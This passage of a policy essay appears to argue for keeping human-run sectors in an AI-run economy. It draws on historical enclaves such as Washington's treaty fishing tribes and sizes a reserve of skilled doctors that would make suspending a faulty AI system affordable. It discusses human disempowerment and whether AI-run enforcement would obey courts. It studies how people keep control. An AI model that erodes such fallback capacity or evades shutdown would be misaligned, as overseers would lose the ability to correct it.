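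The peers kept their legal powers for some time after losing much of their actual power. In November 1909 they rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. The government fought two general elections over the issue and then threatened to have the king create enough new peers to outvote them. In August 1911 the Lords gave in and passed the Parliament Act by 131 votes to 114. The act ended their veto over money bills and reduced their veto over most other bills to a delay of about two years. A 1949 law cut the delay to one year, and in 1999 all but 92 hereditary peers lost their seats.

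The English aristocracy and gentry did better as landowners. *The Oligarchs Charter*, published in La Vie des idées, cites Guy Shrubsole's 2019 estimate that less than 1% of England's population still owns over half its land. But by his figures, corporations, oligarchs and city bankers now own about as much of England's land as the aristocracy and gentry do.

Beren Millidge uses this history in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* to argue that people can't rely on living as the shareholders of an AI-run economy. Part of his explanation for the landed class's decline is that if newcomers capture some of the value in each round of growth, the original owners' share shrinks geometrically. He says that even a 1% loss per round would be enough, though at that rate the share takes 69 rounds to halve. Millidge thinks established owners probably keep less than half of the value,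 and at a loss of 50% per round, their share would fall to about 3% after five rounds.

He also points out that landlords knew what a field would yield, so they could charge a tenant farmer nearly everything he could afford. They had no idea what a factory on the same site would earn, so the factory's owner kept much more of the gain. People who leased land or capital to AI-run firms might know just as little about what those assets were worth to the firms.

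Some readers object that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich. Others reply that these heirs are a tiny remnant of the old landed class. Millidge accepts that descendants of aristocrats may live better than they would have without industrialization, but his argument is about relative power. Another reader notes that aristocrats didn't act as a group. Many profited from industry, so they had no common interest in stopping it, much as individual union members often gained from selling a restriction on machines.

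The case is also weak evidence that owners will lose control of the state in an AI-run economy. British landowners lost much of their political power to voters. Laws of 1867 and 1884 extended the vote to most men, and an elected government broke the Lords' veto. Growth in an AI-run economy wouldn't by itself extend the vote to anyone new.

### Treaty tribes and salmon

Kulveit and colleagues cite Indigenous peoples in North America as their example of a culture that can flourish while staying marginal, and much of the history fits that description. Between 1887 and 1934, US policy divided many reservations into private plots, and tribal land fell from 138 million acres to 48 million. But some tribes in what is now Washington State later gained real power over an industry that outsiders had dominated for decades.

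In 1854 and 1855, tribes in western Washington signed treaties giving up most of their land in return for money, small reservations and the right to fish at their usual places "in common with all citizens of the Territory". The U.S. Supreme Court later recounted that the tribes then made up about three quarters of the area's 10,000 or so inhabitants, and that fish were so plentiful that nobody thought about how to divide them.

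That changed in the late 19th century, when canning made salmon a big business. Outsiders came to dominate the fishery, and state rules that often discriminated against tribal fishers helped push them out. During the 1960s, many fished in defiance of state law and were arrested for it. By the early 1970s, tribal fishers caught perhaps 5% of the harvest.

In 1970 the federal government sued the state on behalf of seven tribes. The tribes claimed as many fish as they needed. The federal government argued for half the fish or as many as the tribes needed, whichever was less, and the state's fisheries department eventually proposed a third. The state's game department said the treaties didn't guarantee the tribes any share.

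The outcome was *United States v. Washington* (1974), known as the Boldt decision after George Boldt, the judge who decided it in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington. He relied on a dictionary and extensive historical research to conclude that "in common with" meant sharing equally, according to the Encyclopedia of Puget Sound's *Words in common with pivotal to Judge Boldt ruling*. The tribes could therefore take up to half of the harvestable fish that passed their traditional fishing places.

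Boldt also ruled that the state could enforce only those limits on tribal fishing that conservation required, and that his court would review future rules before they took effect. A federal appeals court upheld this arrangement in *United States v. State of Washington* (1975). Tribes that met the court's conditions could regulate their own members' fishing, and tribal and state officials came to manage the runs together.

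The decision caused great anger, partly because the tribes had only about 800 commercial fishers, compared with more than 6,600 non-tribal ones. The state's supreme court ruled that the fisheries department couldn't carry out Boldt's order, and the game department refused to comply. Boldt then took over direct supervision of parts of the fishery with the help of federal law enforcement. The district court's *United States v. State of Washington* (1978) records that his court also had its own scientific adviser and a Fisheries Advisory Board. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld most of his interpretation in 1979, but said that the tribes' share should be smaller if they needed less.

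Because the right was to a share of the fish instead of a fixed number, it could grow with the fishery. A court ruled that the share also covered fish bred in hatcheries, which were becoming a larger part of the total, according to ELR's summary of *United States v. Washington* (1980). A promise of a share of AI-run output would likewise have to cover new kinds of output as they appeared.

A fixed share of a resource shrinks when the total does. If a salmon run falls by 80%, half of what remains is a tenth of the original. In 1999 the federal government listed Puget Sound's Chinook salmon as a threatened species. The 1980 ruling had also found that the tribes had an implied right to have the fish's habitat protected. An appeals court later set aside that part, but the tribes went on to sue over road culverts that blocked salmon streams. In 2018 an evenly divided Supreme Court left in place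 an order requiring the state to fix hundreds of the culverts, at a cost of billions of dollars.

The tribes also have a say in international policy. Since 1985 their representative has held one of three votes in the US section of the commission through which the United States and Canada manage Pacific salmon, and the section can't adopt a decision if any of the three voting members objects. A fishing right has given a small minority some control over a state's roads and a veto in negotiations with another country, but no comparable say over matters that don't affect fish.

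### South Africa's reserves

South Africa's Natives Land Act of 1913 set aside about 7% of the country for Africans, who made up around two thirds of the population, and barred them from buying land almost anywhere else. A 1936 law allowed the reserves to expand to about 13%. The laws kept white buyers from taking over the communal farms inside the reserves, but they mainly confined Africans to land that couldn't support them.

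Lewis writes that every imperial power in Africa impoverished the subsistence economy by taking land, demanding forced labor or imposing taxes that drove people to work for employers. In South Africa, families in the reserves needed cash for taxes, so men left for months at a time to work in the gold mines. The sociologist Harold Wolpe later argued that farming in the reserves also subsidized the mines. If a family needed 100 units to live on and its plot provided 40, a mine could pay the father only 60.

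The mines benefited from the reserves' survival as long as that subsidy lasted. The economist Francis Wilson found that black workers in the gold mines earned no more in real terms in 1969 than in 1911, although the industry had grown enormously.

The government later renamed the reserves "homelands" and declared four of them independent between 1976 and 1981, but no other country recognized them as independent. The share of the African population living in the homelands rose from about 40% in 1960 to just over half in 1980, partly because the government forced people out of cities and farming areas reserved for whites. Despite this growth, the homelands' leaders had very little influence on the government that had drawn their borders. Mangosuthu Buthelezi, the leader of KwaZulu, did obstruct the government's plans by refusing independence.

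People from the reserves had more leverage as workers, though this leverage was limited at first. In 1946 the police crushed a strike by more than 60,000 miners within a week, and the mines could also recruit from neighboring countries. But in 1973 a wave of strikes in Durban showed how much industry depended on black labor, and the government legally recognized black unions in 1979. Those unions became part of the mass movement that, along with foreign sanctions, helped end white rule. South Africa abolished the homelands in 1994.

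### Survival and influence

The sizes below measure different things, so they show how each enclave changed but not which was largest.

| Enclave | Size over time | What protected it | Influence outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian handlooms | 6.7 million workers in 1987–88, 3.5 million in 2019–20 | Reserved products and public sympathy | Very little |
| Small Indian manufacturers | 47 reserved products in 1967, over 1,000 in 1996, none after 2015 | A ban on new large domestic rivals | Not enough to keep out imports or save the list |
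| British landowners | Farming fell from 20% of national income in 1851 to 6% in 1901 | Property law and a veto in parliament | Dominant at first, limited after 1911 |
| Washington's treaty tribes | Perhaps 5% of the catch in the early 1970s, a right to up to half since 1974 | Treaties that federal courts enforced | Strong on salmon, weak elsewhere |
| South Africa's reserves | 7% of the land in 1913, about 13% under the 1936 law, abolished in 1994 | Land laws that also confined people | Very little, except through workers' strikes |

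An enclave could survive for generations without much influence. A law favored India's handloom weavers, and many voters sympathized with them. But other Indians could buy powerloom cloth, so the weavers could not gain leverage by withholding their own.

Washington's tribes had the same treaty fishing rights in 1970 as in 1855. Outsiders had wanted the salmon since the 1890s, and tribal fishers had been asserting their rights for decades. The big change was that the federal government sued on the tribes' behalf and a federal judge was willing to run the fishery when state agencies wouldn't obey him. The treaty rights had done little for the tribes until they had an ally who could overrule the state.

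The Lakota, part of the Sioux, had a treaty and a valuable resource but no such ally. An 1868 treaty reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux, prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld compensation of more than $100 million, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land back.

Having something that others need gives people leverage if they can withhold it, but it also gives others a reason to take it. South African miners could strike, though they took decades to organize well enough to win much by it. The Lakota couldn't keep prospectors away from the gold on their land. British landlords could have refused to sell their grain, but by the 1880s Britain could buy grain from Canada or the United States.

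The exceptions did not all succeed for the same reason. An enforceable right and a powerful ally explain the tribes' success better than leverage does, since a strike by 800 fishers would have left more salmon for everyone else. South Africa's workers started with few enforceable rights and succeeded by withholding their labor and, later, with the help of allies at home and abroad. A hospital whose nurses had no leverage would be closer to the tribes' position. It would need a right as specific as the tribes' right to half the fish, and a court prepared to take charge if a ministry or an AI-run supplier refused to comply.

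### A dominant economy run by people

In all of these cases, people also ran the dominant economy, so it still depended on human work. Kulveit and colleagues add that past systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. An AI-run economy might not depend on human work, and it might not collapse if it failed to meet those needs.

People in the enclaves could also join the economy outside. A weaver's daughter could take a job in a mill, and a lord's son could become a company director. In an AI-run economy, someone who left a human-run hospital might find no other work. South Africa's mining companies treated their workers terribly but depended on their labor, which made the strikes effective. If machines had dug the gold, the government could have confined people to the reserves without fearing that the mines would close.

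Allies might be harder to find too. The tribes' lawyers had to persuade a human judge, and federal officers carried out his orders. A human-run sector in an AI-run economy might win a similar ruling from a human court. But if AI systems did the policing, enforcement would depend on whether they obeyed the court.

Other differences favor people. The settlers wanted the salmon for themselves, and the mine owners wanted cheap labor. AI systems that faithfully served people wouldn't have competing wants, although their owners might. People would also enter an AI-run economy already holding the votes, the courts and most of the property. Black South Africans had almost none of these advantages in 1913, and the tribes had few of them when they signed their treaties. Of the groups described here, only the British landowners began from a comparable position.

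## Human-run sectors as a reserve of skill and fallback capacity

India's handloom weavers have very little say over the textile industry, but they still know how to weave. If the mills stopped, they could make some cloth and teach others to make it, provided they could get yarn. A human-run sector in an AI-run economy might be worth keeping for the same reason, even if it had no leverage. Its workers could judge whether AI systems were doing the same work well, keep essential services going if those systems failed or had to be switched off, and train successors.

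Keeping human skill and fallback capacity is a more modest aim than keeping a say over the whole economy, but it has some bearing on control. In the earlier example of a faulty health-service AI, the fault did $10 million of damage a day, and suspending the system cost $50 million a day in cancelled treatment. If human-run wards could provide enough of that treatment to bring the cost of suspension below $10 million a day, the minister could suspend the system at a lower cost than leaving it running.

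### Why a small reserve can be enough

A reserve has to be big enough for the work it might need to do, which depends mostly on population size. In the earlier growth example, human-run output grew by about half over 20 years, while its share of total output fell from 30% to 1.6%. If a hospital system grew by the same amount and could treat every emergency at the start, it could still do so at the end, provided the population stayed the same.

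Governments already preserve some inferior methods as a precaution. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching detailed celestial navigation in the late 1990s because GPS was far more accurate, placing a ship within a few meters where a sextant typically places it within a mile or two. But an enemy can jam GPS, and the academy resumed teaching celestial navigation in 2015. The new lessons took only a few hours, enough to introduce the method but hardly enough to make anyone good at it.

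Cash is another example. Sweden has required its largest banks to provide cash services since 2021, although Swedes now use cash for only a small minority of purchases. In 2025 the Dutch central bank advised households to keep €70 in cash for each adult and €30 for each child. Those amounts are based on about three days of essentials, however rarely a household normally uses cash. But cash is useful only if shops can still accept it when the payment network is down.

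In May 2021, Ireland's public health service shut down its computer systems after a ransomware attack, and staff went back to pen and paper. Hospitals cancelled many appointments, and the recovery took about four months. Care could continue because doctors and nurses were still doing the medical work themselves. Pen and paper wouldn't have been enough if AI systems had been making the diagnoses.

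### How the supply of experts could dry up

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* explains why people who can check AI systems may become scarce just as they become more valuable. Experts learn partly by doing routine work. A junior auditor, for example, learns which details matter by going through accounts beside a senior one. If AI does the routine work more cheaply, firms stop hiring juniors, and a generation later there are too few seniors. The paper calls this the "Missing Junior Loop".

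In the simplest version of its model, S is a profession's stock of experience, Tm is the time its members spend on real work each year, Tsim is the time they spend practicing in simulations, and d is the fraction of experience that disappears each year. The stock settles at

S = (Tm + Tsim) / d

The cost of having a human verify a given piece of AI work is inversely proportional to S, the profession's stock of experience. Suppose a profession does a million hours of real work a year and loses 10% of its experience a year, which keeps S at 10 million hours. If AI takes over 80% of the work, S eventually falls to 2 million and verification costs five times as much. But after ten years S is still about 4.9 million and verification costs only about twice as much, so a government might not notice the problem until many of the experts had gone.

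AI systems could check each other far more cheaply than people could, but the paper warns that systems with the same architecture tend to miss the same errors. It therefore proposes that governments pay for "flight simulators for work" and maintain a "strategic human capital reserve" of experts who could audit machines in a crisis. In the example, people would need 800,000 hours of simulated practice a year to make up for the lost work, or twice that if an hour in a simulator taught them half as much as an hour of work. A human-run sector would help by letting people keep doing some of the real work.

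The paper cites evidence that employment of early-career workers in AI-exposed occupations has fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19% for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs. This evidence fits the argument, but a shortage of senior experts would take many years to appear.

Keeping experts at work also has a drawback, which the paper calls the "Codifier's Curse". When an expert corrects an AI system, she creates a record that developers can use to train its successor. A human-run hospital could refuse to share its records, but experts kept in reserve to check AI systems have to report the errors they find.

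### Colonoscopies with and without AI

The best-known field evidence on loss of skill comes from four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to spot polyps during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues published the study in 2025, and Zhou (2025) summarizes it in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the clinics introduced AI with three months of colonoscopies done without it afterward. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before AI and in 22.4% of 648 unassisted procedures afterward.

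AI may not have caused the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that people with nearly three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. The study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the colon, which strongly affects how much they find. The patients differed too, but one difference should have raised the detection rate, because more of the later patients were men, who are more likely to have adenomas.

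*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that neither the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The average is not very reassuring, because it still fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the sample may have been too small to confirm the drop. The result for advanced adenomas is better evidence against a loss of skill, because their detection hardly changed.

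A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of procedures at the start and 27.2% at the end. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. That final rate was not significantly different from their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

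The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. But their trial could have missed a modest effect, partly because three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. So it seems unlikely that a few months of AI assistance would ruin an experienced doctor's skills. But the doctors in both studies kept doing colonoscopies, and the AI only pointed out suspicious spots. In an AI-run clinic, a machine might do the whole procedure, and neither study shows how well a doctor would do one after ten years without practice.

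### Learners and pilots

A reserve also needs new members, and people who learn with AI may never acquire the skill. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this "never-skilling", as distinct from losing a skill one already has.

Experiments on learning with AI have had mixed results. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin with 52 software developers. Those who used AI during a learning task scored 17% lower on a later test without it. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports trials with 1,222 participants on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, but after it was removed they did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it.

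By contrast, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that AI helped students learn. A study session without AI raised their test scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly another quarter of a standard deviation. A smaller gain remained a week later.

How people used AI may explain much of the disagreement. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of such experiments, reports that people who asked for explanations or hints generally did better afterward than people who asked for finished answers. But the participants chose how to use AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. A teaching hospital could probably let trainees use AI as a tutor, but it would have to make them do the work themselves and test them without AI.

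Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with varying levels of automation. Only two said they ever practiced with both the autopilot and the steering guidance display turned off, but the pilots' control of the aircraft was mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position without a map display and noticing that an instrument had failed.

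Manual skills can fade too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, performed worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. Retired surgeons would therefore make a poor reserve, even if they had distinguished careers.

The pilots' difficulty in noticing failures is especially worrying for people who only supervise. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) refers to the "ironies of automation", in which operators who no longer do the routine work may become less able to step in during rare failures, even though that is why they are still employed.

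### How many people one service would need

Suppose a country of 10 million people needs 300,000 colonoscopies a year and AI-run clinics do nearly all of them. In a long outage most patients can wait, but a tenth can't. That leaves 600 urgent procedures a week over a 50-week year. If a doctor can do 30 a week, 20 doctors must be working at any time. Allowing for leave, illness and distance between hospitals, the country needs a reserve of 40 doctors.

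Each of them has to do enough real procedures to stay competent, say 200 a year. They also have to train their replacements. Pedersen and colleagues cite research that put the experience trainees need at 325 colonoscopies for male patients and 539 for female patients, so 900 per trainee is a cautious allowance. If N is the number of doctors, p their yearly practice, t the number of procedures needed to train a successor and L the length of a career in years, people have to perform this many colonoscopies a year:

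N × (p + t/L) = 40 × (200 + 900/25) = 9,440

That is about 3% of the total. If each one costs $800 more than an AI-run procedure, the reserve costs $7.6 million a year, or 76 cents per resident.

| Share of the service that must continue | Doctors in reserve | Colonoscopies by people each year | Share of all colonoscopies | Extra cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 9,440 | 3% | $7.6 million |
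| 50% | 200 | 47,200 | 16% | $38 million |
| 100% | 400 | 94,400 | 31% | $76 million |

Even if human doctors had to be able to take over every procedure in an emergency, they would need to do less than a third of them in normal times, because doctors can do many more in an emergency than they need for practice. The number of doctors needed doesn't depend on the size of the AI-run economy. If the economy grew 38-fold, the country would still need 40 doctors for urgent cases, and they would cost a much smaller share of national income unless their pay rose as fast.

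The 40 doctors could also rebuild the profession. If each trained one newcomer every two years, and the newcomers then did the same, there would be 320 doctors after six years and 640 after eight, ignoring retirements. A country with no doctors left would have nobody to supervise the first trainees.

The reserve also has a medical drawback. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI help and 36.7% without it. If AI-run clinics had the same advantage, about 755 of the 9,440 patients a year would leave the human-run clinic with an adenoma that AI would have caught. The clinic could have an AI system check the video after the doctor finishes her own examination and before the patient leaves. That would catch many of the missed adenomas, though doctors who knew about the second check might look less carefully.

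These figures cover only the doctors. The clinic would also need nurses, instruments that people can operate, and enough supplies to last through an outage that might stop its AI-run suppliers too.

### Skills kept only in simulation

A simulator is cheaper than a real clinic and harms nobody, so a finance ministry might prefer to maintain the whole reserve of skill with simulators. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* expects AI to make simulated practice much better, but argues that it can only bring people up to the current state of knowledge, because AI can learn any task that people can simulate perfectly.

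That limit matters more for judging AI than for filling in for it. A doctor who has practiced on simulated patients may be able to treat ordinary emergencies while the AI systems are off. But she will be less prepared to notice that an AI system is mishandling a disease the simulator doesn't include. If the same kind of AI also writes her training scenarios, she may develop the same blind spots.

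Aviation regulators favor some manual flying on real flights as well as in simulators, because constant use of automation can weaken pilots' skills. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), advises airlines to include manual flying in training and, when feasible, on ordinary flights. The US Federal Aviation Administration has suggested extensive manual flying in normal operations, whereas EASA wants a careful assessment of conditions such as weather and traffic first. EASA's advice isn't binding, and airlines' policies range from using full automation nearly all the time to switching it off whenever possible.

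### Services too complex to run by hand

In December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the control systems of three electricity companies. Workers drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them.

If AI systems redesigned the power grid, it might balance millions of batteries, vehicles and factories every second. No number of skilled people could do that by hand. To run the grid without AI, the country would need a simpler method, perhaps with fixed schedules and planned power cuts, and would have to keep the equipment for it.

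A health service would face a similar problem. In the earlier example, where AI systems made two million decisions a day, a reserve of 500 people could take over only 1% of them. The service would need to choose in advance which decisions to drop. Taking over from the AI would become harder if treatments came to depend on constant adjustments that only AI can make, because human staff couldn't continue those treatments at all.

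### A fallback nobody dares to use

People who have a skill may still not use it. AVweb's *FAA Wants Action On Declining Pilot Skills* reports that the FAA warned the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) that pilots without enough manual experience may hesitate to take control when automation fails. An ICAO working group later found that many pilots rely too much on automated systems (Massy-Beresford and Broderick, *ICAO Study*).

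A doctor has another reason to hesitate. Allan Tucker, a professor of artificial intelligence, told Science Media Centre Spain that it may feel less risky to agree with an AI system than to overrule it and have to defend a mistake. A minister deciding whether to switch off a hospital's AI would be in a similar position. It might be hard to trace any particular death to her decision if she left a faulty system running, whereas if she switched it off, every patient who died in the human-run wards that week could become a news story.

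Regular drills would make it easier to decide whether to shut down AI, because the person deciding would know roughly what a shutdown does. A region could run one of its hospitals without AI for a day each month, after moving the most fragile patients elsewhere. Some patients would get worse care on those days, and a manager who quietly skipped a drill would probably save money and get no complaints. Lawmakers could make skipping harder by fixing the dates in law and requiring hospitals to publish the results.
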